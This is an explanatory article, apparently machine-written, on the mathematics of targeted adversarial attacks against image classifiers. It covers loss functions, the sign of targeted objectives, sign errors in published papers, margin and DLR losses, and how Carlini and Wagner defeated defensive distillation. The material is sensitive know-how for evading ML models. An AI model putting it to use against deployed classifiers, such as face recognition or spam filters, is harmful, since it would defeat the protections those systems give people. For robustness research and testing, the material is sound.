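# How targeted adversarial attacks are formulated, for a target label and for a target mask

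## Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-studied case, the input is a photograph and the model is an image classifier, which assigns each photograph to one class from a fixed list. The alteration can be too faint for a person to see. In a targeted adversarial attack, the attacker picks one wrong class in advance and looks for a change that makes the model output that class. Researchers have also applied the idea to segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image separately.

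The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies such attacks as "evasion" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attacker changes only the input to a model that has already been trained. Finding the right change is an optimisation problem that closely resembles the one used to train the model.

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture of h by w pixels has hw numbers, and a colour picture has 3hw, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale every value to lie between 0 and 1, as is usual in this literature. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is then a vector x of 150,528 numbers in [0,1].

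The classifier is a function that takes this vector and returns one number per class. These numbers are the logits, z₁ to zₘ for m classes. A logit is a raw score: it can be negative, it has no upper limit, and only the differences between logits matter. To read the scores as probabilities one applies the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Each pᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the pᵢ sum to 1. The classifier outputs the label with the largest probability. This label also has the largest logit, because the softmax preserves the order of the logits.

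For example, a toy model with three classes receives an image of a cat and outputs logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ostrich. The exponentials of these logits add up to about 23.80, and dividing each exponential by that sum gives the class probabilities. The true label (y), the correct class of the unmodified image, is cat. The target label (t), the wrong class that an attacker wants, is ostrich.

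| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Cross-entropy toward this class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (true label y) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | 0.170 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | 2.170 |
| Ostrich (target label t) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | 3.170 |

The last column holds the cross-entropy, the most common loss function for classifiers. A loss is a single number that measures how far the model's output is from some desired output. Cross-entropy toward a class k is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to k:

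loss = −log pₖ

The loss is zero if the model gives k a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero. Substituting the softmax into the formula shows that the loss equals the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, minus the logit of k. In the toy model that logarithm is 3.170, so subtracting the logits 3, 1 and 0 gives losses of 0.170, 2.170 and 3.170.

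The definition allows k to be any class, including an incorrect one. The same image and model have a small loss for "cat" and a large one for "ostrich". Someone training the model to recognise the cat minimises the first, while an attacker who wants the image classified as an ostrich minimises the second.

### Changing the weights, changing the image

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters, written θ. Training means choosing them. The lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, written for a course at MIT, write the task as

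minimise over θ: loss(θ, x, y)

with the loss averaged over many training images x and their correct labels y. The images stay as they are and the weights move. The usual way to move them is gradient descent: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which states for each weight how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases, and take a small step the other way. Repeat this over the training set many times and the model gives high probability to the right classes.

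An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image x instead. The attacker adds a perturbation (δ), a vector with one entry for each pixel value, and evaluates the loss at x + δ. The input gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to x, and each of its entries gives the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. Slides from the University of Toronto illustrate the attack with a picture that the model labels "panda". Gradient descent, which changes the weights during training, here changes the pixels until the model outputs "vulture".

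The software that trains a network can also compute the input gradient, because it already works backward from the loss through every layer and only has to continue one step further, to the image. The first backward step computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. For cross-entropy toward class k, this derivative is the probability of that logit's class, minus one if the class is k. With k = cat, the toy model gives −0.156 for the cat logit, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for ostrich.

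Suppose brightening one pixel changes the three logits at rates of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. Multiplying each rate by the loss's derivative with respect to that logit and adding the products gives about 0.12, which is the pixel's entry in the input gradient. The entry is positive, so brightening the pixel slightly lowers the model's confidence in "cat". The full input gradient contains one such entry for every pixel value.

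Tiny changes can matter partly because an image has so many pixels. Mądry and colleagues analyze a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the attacker shifts every value by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift raises the output, and the total rise is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 150,528 pixel values, weights of size 0.01 and shifts of 0.006, the output rises by about 9, three times the gap between cat and ostrich in the toy model. If the attacker picks the directions at random instead, the shifts mostly cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.02.

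This fits experiments on real networks, where random noise rarely fools the classifier but a perturbation of the same size computed from the gradient often does. Deep networks are not linear, but the most popular kind is piecewise linear, and the hypothesis that near-linear behaviour explains adversarial examples goes back to 2014. Carlini and Wagner judged that it "appears to be true". It remains a hypothesis, and the attacks work whether or not it is right.

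The training objective also helps explain the vulnerability. Training lowers the average loss on images drawn from some natural source, and it does not involve searching for the worst image near a given photograph. Mądry and colleagues therefore think the vulnerability should not surprise anyone, because the model is good at the task its designers optimised it for, and that task did not include resisting a deliberate search.

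### The ostrich images

Around 2013, when neural networks had just begun to reach human-level scores on several image benchmarks, Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, and his colleagues reported that a network could misclassify a photograph after a change too small to alter what the photograph shows. This surprised people, because one would expect a network that recognises objects in new photographs to tolerate such a change. Szegedy and his colleagues used the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels to search for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen label.

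Their best-known demonstration used AlexNet, the network whose success in the 2012 ImageNet competition had set off the boom in deep learning. They took photographs of quite different things, all of which AlexNet classified correctly, and perturbed each one slightly. AlexNet then labelled them all "ostrich". The experimenters had chosen that label in advance, whereas a model that was merely fragile would have made different errors on different pictures.

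They reported an average distortion of 0.006508 over 64 examples. To compute the distortion, take the difference between the perturbed and the original image at each pixel value, square the differences, average the squares over all n values, and take the square root:

distortion = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n )

where x′ = x + δ. This is a root mean square, and it is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the pixels. On the scale of 0 to 255 in which computers usually store images, 0.006508 comes to about 1.7 steps of brightness. The figure describes a typical change and puts no ceiling on any single one. Shifting every value by 0.0065 produces this distortion, and so does shifting one value in a hundred by 0.065 and leaving the rest alone. It is also an average over examples, so some of the 64 images needed a larger change than others.

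In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy dates the discovery of adversarial examples to 2011 and recalls that they went unpublished for almost two years because he was "too lazy to publish". By the time the joint paper appeared in late 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues had already published gradient-based attacks that year. NIST treats the two discoveries as independent. It dates the earliest known attacks of this general kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed in 2004 by work on fooling the linear classifiers in spam filters. The 2013 paper on AlexNet added evidence that deep networks, then the most accurate image classifiers available, had the same weakness. More than a decade later, NIST still describes protection against adversarial examples as a "well-known challenge", and stronger attacks have broken a long series of published defences.

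### What counts as an adversarial example

The term "adversarial example" has broadened since 2013. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, says he coined it while helping to write the paper, and used it then for small or imperceptible changes to a clean image. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers to define it more widely, as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. Under this definition, the input need not resemble an earlier image or succeed in causing a mistake. He includes failed attempts so that he can discuss a model's error rate on adversarial examples, which would always be 100 per cent if only successful ones counted. He also measures the mistake against the correct answer, regardless of what a human viewer perceives.

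Work on image classifiers has largely kept to a narrower definition of an adversarial example. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, still requires that the sample look realistic to humans and mislead the network. The narrower definition is convenient for setting up an optimisation problem because it supplies a starting image x and a perturbation δ of measurable size. The adversarial example is then x + δ.

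In the narrow sense, an adversarial attack can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model's output on x + δ is any label other than the true label y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the output is t, a label other than y that the attacker chose beforehand. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder trying to get past a face-recognition system into a secure building. The intruder needs the system to mistake him for a person with access, since being mistaken for a random stranger would not get him in.

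Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, but the converse is not true. In the toy model, suppose the attacker lowers the cat logit from 3 to 0.5 and leaves dog at 1 and ostrich at 0. Dog now has the largest logit, so the untargeted attack has succeeded, but the attack targeting ostrich has not. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that targeted attacks are harder because an untargeted attacker only has to lower the model's confidence in the correct answer, while a targeted attacker has to raise its confidence in one particular wrong answer. For the cat image, the attacker has to raise the ostrich logit above the other two or lower the other two below it.

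### What the attacker can see

Computing the input gradient requires access to the model's parameters, which the attacker has in a white-box attack. Carlini and Wagner assume complete access to the architecture and all parameters. NIST's definition of a white-box attack also includes access to the training data, which an attacker does not need to compute the input gradient.

In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot read the model's parameters or gradients but can usually send it images and see its output. If the model returns probabilities or logits, the attacker can estimate the gradient by altering the image slightly and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only the final label, the attacker has less information, although NIST reports that recent methods still typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" inconsistently, for anything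 from no information to partial knowledge of the model, and asks them to state the access they allow. This is a fair request because a success rate is hard to interpret without that information.

Few attackers of a real system would have white-box access. Researchers assume it anyway, mainly to test a model against the worst case, because a defence that works only while its details stay secret has not been shown to be robust. Carlini and Wagner also justify the assumption by pointing out that an attacker with only black-box access can train a substitute model, run the white-box attack on it, and rely on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made on one model to fool another.

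## The targeted objective and the sign of the loss

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of any loss at x. The attacker must then choose which label the loss refers to and whether to increase or decrease the loss. A targeted attack that uses cross-entropy decreases the loss computed for the target label t. At least two papers, however, print a formula that, taken literally, would move the model's output away from the target.

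### The two objectives

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, give the targeted problem in its standard form. They write it in terms of the altered image, and in terms of the perturbation δ it becomes:

minimise over δ: L(f(x + δ), t)

subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

Here n is the number of pixel values, and δ is the only quantity the attacker may change. The function f is the trained classifier, so f(x + δ) is the list of class probabilities for the altered image. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, and its second argument is the label it compares those probabilities with.

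The first condition limits the size of the perturbation δ, measured by its norm ‖δ‖, to at most the perturbation budget ε. The perturbations that satisfy this condition make up the norm ball. Chen and colleagues mostly use the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value, so a budget of 0.03 lets every value change by up to 0.03 in either direction.

The second condition keeps the result a valid image. A pixel value already at 1 cannot go higher, even if the budget would allow it. Chen and colleagues put this condition in a footnote, and *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (Weng, Luo and Li, 2024) omits it from an otherwise matching formula.

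Szegedy and his colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label, without setting a limit on its size. Carlini and Wagner explain that, in practice, Szegedy's group minimised the loss toward the target plus a constant c times the squared size of the change, and repeated the search with different values of c. This version, too, minimises the loss toward the target.

Mądry and colleagues give the untargeted counterpart:

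maximise over δ: L(f(x + δ), y)

with δ again restricted to a set of small perturbations. This objective contains the true label y where the targeted one has t, and it calls for a maximum where the targeted one calls for a minimum. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes the same two changes in the algorithms: to turn an untargeted attack into a targeted one, replace the label in the loss and reverse the sign of the step.

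Changing only the sign of the loss, or only the label, has the opposite of the intended effect. If only the sign changes, the attack minimises the loss toward the true label y, which makes the model more confident in the correct answer. If only the label changes, the attack maximises the loss toward the target t, which makes the model less confident in the target.

### When "maximise" is correct

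The attacker minimises L when it is the cross-entropy toward t, −log p(t), because this loss falls as the model's probability for t rises. People also speak of "maximising" L, which is correct when L is a score that rises with the model's confidence in t, such as log p(t).

These are the same problem in different notation. Multiplying a function by −1 turns its graph upside down, so the new graph has its highest point at the same perturbation where the old one had its lowest. The perturbation that minimises −log p(t) is therefore the one that maximises log p(t). Since the logarithm always rises when its argument rises, this perturbation also maximises p(t) itself:

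arg min −log p(t) = arg max log p(t) = arg max p(t)

where "arg min" and "arg max" stand for the perturbation at which the minimum or maximum occurs, and all three searches run over the same allowed set.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, carry out this conversion explicitly. They begin with the wish to maximise log p(t), which means moving the image in the direction of the sign of its gradient. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero), so every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down. Because cross-entropy is minus the log-probability, the sign of ∇ log p(t) equals the sign of −∇L. Their step toward a target label is therefore

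x ← x − α · sign(∇L(f(x), t))

with a small step size α, while their untargeted step is

x ← x + α · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

After each step they clip the image so that it stays within the budget.

Carlini and Wagner use the same minus sign in their single-step version, the targeted fast gradient method, which subtracts ε times the sign of the gradient of the loss for t. They explain that the gradient determines whether to raise or lower each pixel's intensity to reduce the loss. The targeted attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) aims to maximise the target's probability, and its formula also has a minus sign.

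A plus sign can also be correct. Lecture slides from the University of Oslo (2021) present a targeted attack as gradient *ascent*, in which the attacker repeatedly adds to the image a small multiple of the gradient of the target's logit. The logit is a score, so increasing it moves the attack toward the target. The correct sign in any such formula depends on whether L gets smaller or larger as the model becomes more confident in t.

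### Descent and ascent in the toy model

In the toy model, the cross-entropy toward ostrich is 3.17, and its gradient with respect to the logits is

(0.844, 0.114, 0.042 − 1) = (0.844, 0.114, −0.958)

for cat, dog and ostrich in that order. Raising the cat logit would increase the loss and raising the ostrich logit would reduce it. Gradient descent subtracts this vector, so it lowers cat by 0.844, lowers dog a little and raises ostrich by 0.958. Gradient ascent adds the vector and does the reverse.

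Suppose the attacker could move the logits directly, with a step size of 1, recomputing the gradient before the second step:

| Move | Logits (cat, dog, ostrich) | Probabilities (cat, dog, ostrich) | Loss toward ostrich | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 3.170 | Cat |
| One step of descent | 2.16, 0.89, 0.96 | 0.632, 0.177, 0.191 | 1.657 | Cat |
| Two steps of descent | 1.52, 0.71, 1.77 | 0.368, 0.163, 0.469 | 0.757 | Ostrich |
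| One step of ascent | 3.84, 1.11, −0.96 | 0.932, 0.061, 0.008 | 4.873 | Cat |
| Two steps of ascent | 4.78, 1.17, −1.95 | 0.972, 0.027, 0.001 | 6.754 | Cat |

Two steps of descent on the loss toward t change the output to "ostrich". Two steps of ascent raise the probability of "cat" from 84 to 97 per cent. Ascent raises every logit except t's in proportion to its class's current probability, so the most probable class gets the largest increase, and this is the correct class if the model's original prediction was right.

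A real attacker can change the logits only by changing the pixels. In the earlier example, brightening the pixel changes the three logits at rates of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. Multiplying these rates by the gradient above and adding the products gives −0.78, so brightening the pixel reduces the loss toward ostrich. An attacker who uses the correct sign therefore brightens it, while one who uses the wrong sign darkens it and also moves every other pixel in the wrong direction.

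Such a mistake could mislead someone testing a model's robustness. The attack would run without an error message and the loss would change steadily, but hardly any image would end up with the target label. The tester might then conclude that the model was resistant.

### Equation 2

Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, attack a segmentation model from Meta that outlines whichever object the user indicates. Before turning to segmentation, they restate the targeted attack on an ordinary classifier. Their Equation 2 is

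δ* = max over δ ∈ S of L(f(x_clean + δ; θ), y_t)

where x_clean is the unmodified image, S is the set of allowed perturbations and y_t is the target label. If L is cross-entropy, the equation has the wrong sign.

Equation 2 is correct only if L is a score, which is a possible reading because Zheng and colleagues do not define L at that point. In Equation 5, however, they minimize L, and there it measures the gap between the image features of the altered picture and those of a target picture. L would therefore have to change from a score to a distance within a few pages. Equation 4 is also a minimization, of the squared difference between the model's output and the desired output.

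A related paper suggests how the "max" got there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, had already studied attacks on the same model, and the two papers have an author in common, Chaoning Zhang. Equation 2 of *Attack-SAM* is

δ* = max over δ ∈ S of loss(f(x_clean + δ; θ), Y)

Here Y is the label from the original data pair, and Zhang and colleagues add that the loss is often cross-entropy. This is the untargeted form, so "max" is right. Apart from the label, the two equations are almost identical. Zheng and colleagues most likely adapted the earlier equation, replacing the label with the target label but keeping the "max". This is an inference from the notation, as they do not comment on it. The "max" does not affect their segmentation experiments, because the attacks they ran follow the equations that minimise.

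Both versions of Equation 2 also need "arg max" in place of "max", because the maximum of a loss is a single number, whereas δ* is a perturbation with one entry for each pixel value. Writing "max" is common and harmless shorthand, and Mądry and colleagues also write "δ* = max" in their notes. Weng and colleagues write "arg min" for the targeted problem, which is correct in both operator and direction.

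*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) also gets the sign wrong when it describes the targeted method of Kurakin and colleagues. According to the survey, the attacker maximises the target's log-probability by stepping along the sign of −∇ log p, but a step in that direction lowers it. Kurakin and colleagues gave two equivalent expressions, one with ∇ log p and one with −∇L, and the survey seems to have combined them.

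The equations in *RaPA* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) do not establish the sign of the loss. The paper is about targeted attacks, and it defines the attack as the arg max of L(f(x_adv)), where x_adv is the adversarial example. It gives cross-entropy as an example of L but does not specify the label. The formula is a targeted attack if L is minus the cross-entropy toward t, and an untargeted one if L is the cross-entropy toward y. The paper later discusses *minimising* the same L plus a penalty, which would fit cross-entropy toward t but would make the first formula wrong.

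The habit of writing "max" may come from research on defences. One standard way to make a classifier more robust is to train it on the worst perturbed version of each image, which Mądry and colleagues write as a minimum over the weights θ of a maximum over δ. The inner maximum is the untargeted attack, so many researchers first meet adversarial examples as a maximisation problem.

### Two classes, and more than two

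The untargeted and targeted objectives are the same if the model has only two classes. In that case p(y) and p(t) add up to 1, so any perturbation that lowers one raises the other by the same amount. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that many security classifiers have only two classes, such as malicious and benign files or spam and legitimate mail.

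With the logits ordered (y, t), descent on the loss for label t moves them along (−p(y), p(y)), and ascent on the loss for label y moves them along (−p(t), p(t)). Both vectors are positive multiples of (−1, 1), so they have the same direction and differ only in length.

If the toy model had no dog class, its logits would be 3 and 0 and its probabilities 0.953 and 0.047. The targeted and untargeted steps would then point the same way, but the targeted step would be about 20 times as long. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient discards the length, so it would make the same change to the image in either case. Maximising the loss toward t would still be wrong, because with two classes that is the same as maximising the probability of y.

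With the dog back in the model, the two objectives are no longer equivalent. Ascent on the loss toward cat moves the cat, dog and ostrich logits along (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042). The cat logit falls, as the attacker intends, but the dog logit rises nearly three times as fast as the ostrich logit. If the attacker again moves the logits directly with a step size of 1, the output changes to "dog" after five steps, with probabilities of 0.55 for dog, 0.35 for cat and 0.09 for ostrich.

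The two objectives can require opposite changes to the same pixel. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the dog logit at a rate of 1, lowers the ostrich logit at a rate of 0.5 and leaves the cat logit unchanged. The loss toward cat then rises at a rate of about 0.09, so the untargeted attacker brightens the pixel. The loss toward ostrich also rises, at about 0.59, so the targeted attacker darkens it.

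Untargeted attacks on real classifiers also tend to produce the runner-up class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) reports that untargeted attacks on pictures of cats tend to produce "dog", even though the objective allows any wrong class. In the model it examines, pictures of cats and dogs have similar internal representations.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and Pintor (2021) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* that 71 per cent of the adversarial examples that transferred from one model to another received a wrong label that was among the model's top five predictions for the unmodified image. ImageNet classifiers usually choose among 1,000 classes, so a wrong label picked at random would be in the top five less than 1 per cent of the time. They also found that many untargeted errors were confusions between classes with similar meanings.

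Kurakin and colleagues noted that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another. They wanted more striking errors, such as a dog labelled as an airplane, so they introduced a targeted method that puts a particular label into the loss.

Targeted attacks can also produce untargeted adversarial examples, but this takes more computation. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists two usual ways to make an untargeted example: lower the probability of the correct class, or run several targeted attacks and keep the result with the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner regard the untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack for every wrong class and taking the closest result. On ImageNet, targeting every wrong class would take 999 attacks per image.

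## Loss functions that stand for "classified as the target"

A targeted attack succeeds when the target's logit is larger than every other logit. Gradient descent cannot use this condition directly as a score, with 1 if the model outputs t and 0 if it does not, because the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the score jumps between 0 and 1. In the toy model, raising the ostrich logit from 0 to 0.5 leaves the output at "cat" and the score at 0, although the attack has made progress.

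Attackers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that takes the place of the yes-or-no condition. Carlini and Wagner ask for a function f such that

f(x + δ) ≤ 0 if and only if the model outputs t

Zero is a convention, and any known threshold would work. The function also needs a usable gradient until the attack succeeds, because without one the attacker can't tell how to change the input. Several popular losses meet only one of these requirements.

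### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy toward t, −log p(t), has a gradient, but no single loss value separates success from failure. If the loss is below log 2, then p(t) is above one half and the model must output t. If the loss is above log m, where m is the number of classes, then p(t) is below 1/m and another class must have a higher probability. Between these values, the loss does not determine the label. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, that range runs from 0.69 to 6.91.

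Two steps of descent in the toy model gave a loss of 0.757 and the output "ostrich". Suppose another perturbation gives probabilities of 0.52 for cat, 0 for dog and 0.48 for ostrich. Its loss is lower, at 0.734, but the output is still "cat", because cat has all the remaining probability.

*Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) gives an example from an untargeted attack, which tries to raise the cross-entropy with the true label. It compares two altered versions of a picture from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The model still classified one version correctly at a loss of 1.196 but misclassified the other at a lower loss of 1.057.

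### The margin loss and κ

The loss that Carlini and Wagner settled on compares logits directly:

max( largest non-target logit − z(t), −κ )

where z(t) is the target's logit. On the toy logits of 3, 1 and 0 it equals 3 − 0 = 3. It falls to zero when the target draws level with its strongest rival, so (ties aside) it meets the surrogate condition exactly.

Its gradient with respect to the logits is +1 for the strongest rival, −1 for the target and 0 for every other class. If the attacker moves the toy logits directly with a step size of 1, they go from (3, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 1) and then to (1, 1, 2), which the model labels "ostrich". If the cat logit had fallen below the dog logit first, the +1 would have applied to the dog logit instead.

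The confidence parameter κ ≥ 0 sets how far the attack continues after the label changes to the target. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling and its gradient becomes zero once the target's logit is the largest. With κ = 5, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds the next-largest by 5, when p(t) is about 148 times the next-largest probability. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main attacks. They also propose using a larger κ to make high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model, then testing whether these transfer to a defended one.

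### The target logit alone

*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) uses a still simpler loss, −z(t), which equals 0 in the toy model. Its derivative with respect to the target logit stays at −1 however confident the model becomes.

This loss has no threshold that marks success. A target logit of 5 means success if the cat logit is 4 but failure if it is 6. This matters little in practice, because the attacker can check the model's label after each step. It matters more in formulations like Carlini and Wagner's, where the same search also keeps the perturbation small and should stop pushing toward t once it has succeeded.

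### The difference-of-logits ratio

Multiplying all of a model's logits by 100 doesn't change the label it gives any image, but it raises the toy model's margin loss from 3 to 300 and its cross-entropy toward ostrich from 3.17 to 300. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to remove this dependence on scale. The DLR loss divides one difference between logits by another, so the factor of 100 cancels.

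Write the logits in decreasing order as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The targeted version, arranged for minimising, is

(z(y) − z(t)) / (s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2)

Croce and Hein maximise its negative.

The formula needs a fourth logit to keep the gradient from vanishing when the target is in third place. The untargeted version divides by s₁ − s₃. With that denominator, the toy model would give (3 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1, and the ratio would stay at 1 after any small change to the logits, so the gradient would be zero. Averaging the third and fourth logits prevents this. If the toy model gains a truck class with a logit of −1, the targeted loss is 3/3.5, or about 0.857.

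The numerator compares the target only with the true label, so a negative value does not guarantee that the model outputs the target label. With logits of 0.5 for cat, 1 for dog, 0.8 for ostrich and −1 for truck, the loss is −0.24 and the model outputs "dog". This does not matter for Croce and Hein's purpose, because they want to know whether a model can be fooled in any way, and they run the loss against nine target classes per image.

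| Loss, to be minimised | Value on cat 3, dog 1, ostrich 0 | What its value implies about the label | Derivative with respect to the target logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.170 | Below 0.693 guarantees t; the converse fails | p(t) − 1 |
| Margin loss, κ = 0 | 3 | Reaches 0 exactly on success | −1 until success, then 0 |
| Target logit | 0 | Nothing | −1 |
| Targeted DLR | Undefined; 0.857 with truck at −1 | Below 0 means only that t beats y | About −0.16 with truck at −1 |

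Croce and Hein compared the untargeted forms of three of these losses on 43 models trained to resist small perturbations. With the same search procedure, the models' average accuracy was 54.0 per cent under attacks using cross-entropy, 49.5 per cent with the margin loss and 48.5 per cent with DLR. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so testing with cross-entropy alone would have overestimated the models' robustness by about five points on average. The margin loss was close to DLR on average, but on individual models it did up to 21 per cent worse and never more than 5 per cent better.

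### Seven candidates

Carlini and Wagner chose the margin loss after comparing seven objectives. For each objective, they minimised the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times the objective. They used 1,000 random instances from MNIST, a set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. For each instance, they tried 20 values of c by binary search and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent at each value. They also varied how they kept the pixels between 0 and 1, which made less difference than the choice of objective.

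The results below use the same method of handling pixel limits as the paper's final attack. Distortion here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The hardest target is the wrong digit that proved most difficult for each image. "Softplus" is a smooth curve that replaces the sharp corner where a loss stops at zero.

| Objective | Mean distortion, random target | Success, random target | Success, hardest target |
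|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy toward t | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| Largest other probability minus p(t), stopped at zero | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| The same with softplus | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| 0.5 minus p(t), stopped at zero | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
| A logarithm of p(t) | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
| Largest other logit minus z(t), stopped at zero | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
| The same with softplus | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

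Each distortion is an average over successful attacks only, so the 3.22 in the second row looks better than it is because it leaves out the 56 per cent of cases in which the attack failed. Among the objectives that always succeeded, the logit margin needed the least distortion and cross-entropy the most. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, which seems inconsistent with their finding that three other objectives failed about half the time. Two of their printed formulas also contain errors: the cross-entropy objective has the wrong sign, and the logarithm in the fifth row has a negative argument.

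The same difference behaves very differently when taken between probabilities rather than logits. The derivative of p(t) with respect to its own logit is p(t)(1 − p(t)). If the model gives the target a probability of one in a million, the derivative is also about one in a million, and the attack makes almost no progress unless c is enormous. Carlini and Wagner found that the target logit rises almost in a straight line between the original image and the adversarial one, so p(t) follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep. A value of c large enough to start the attack is far too large on the steep part, where distortion then has almost no effect on the search. For the objective "0.5 minus p(t)", the average c was a million.

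They offer the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it does not fit the formula, because the derivative with respect to the target logit, p(t) − 1, is close to −1 when p(t) is tiny. The extra distortion more likely arises because cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed, so the search keeps accepting larger perturbations to increase confidence.

### Defensive distillation

The success of defensive distillation, a well-known defence proposed by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, depended on the attacker's choice of loss. The defence appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The defender trains a first network with all its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax, then records the network's probabilities for the training images. For example, the network might give a handwritten 7 an 80 per cent chance of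 being a seven and a 20 per cent chance of being a one. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again with its logits divided by T, and removes the division when the second network goes into use.

The second network has learned to produce logits that remain large after division by T. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

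A program that computes the softmax first and the loss afterwards fails on logits of this size. Multiplying the toy logits by 100 makes the probability of "ostrich" about 10⁻¹³⁰. The usual 32-bit format can't hold a positive number smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero and the gradient is lost. Older attacks that used cross-entropy then stopped without having changed the input.

In exact arithmetic, the gradient toward the target is still +1 for the cat logit and −1 for the ostrich logit, and a program that computes the loss directly from the logits would return these values. In an untargeted attack, however, even the exact gradient of the cross-entropy toward y approaches zero as p(y) approaches one. Croce and Hein show this on a published CIFAR-10 defence that did not involve distillation. The gradient was zero at almost every pixel value and the attack was ineffective until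 they divided the logits by a constant.

With their margin loss, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the distilled networks. For random targets, distillation raised the mean distortion from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value, although the CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax also made the Szegedy group's older attack work on these networks, but not the single-step fast gradient method. Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why the fast gradient method still failed.

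An attack that uses logits can still fail. An earlier one by Papernot and colleagues picked pixels that raised the target logit while lowering the sum of all the others, and it also failed on distilled networks. It would reject a pixel that raised the target logit by 10 if the same pixel raised the logit of the least likely class by 15, even though that class had no chance of becoming the output. The margin loss avoids this problem because it compares the target logit only with the largest of the others.

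*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* calls this kind of protection gradient masking, because the defence hides useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner defeated distillation within a year.

### After the label has changed

The gradient of cross-entropy toward t also becomes very small late in the attack, because the derivative p(t) − 1 approaches zero as p(t) approaches one. If the toy logits reach (0, 0, 10), the derivative is about −0.00009.

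This hardly matters for a white-box attack, because the model already outputs "ostrich". An attacker who relies on transfer to a second model has a reason to continue, because that model has different class boundaries. An image that the first model only just classifies as an ostrich may well be classified as a cat by the second. For every method they compare, Su and colleagues report success rates of about 98 per cent on the model used to make the examples and far lower rates on other models.

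Zhao and colleagues compared the target-logit loss with cross-entropy on 1,000 ImageNet-like images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They made the adversarial examples on one network, ResNet-50, and tested them on another, DenseNet-121. After 20 iterations, cross-entropy succeeded on 26.9 per cent of images and the target logit on 29.3 per cent. After 300 iterations, the figures were 42.6 and 72.5 per cent. Earlier studies missed this difference because they had usually stopped at 20 iterations or fewer.

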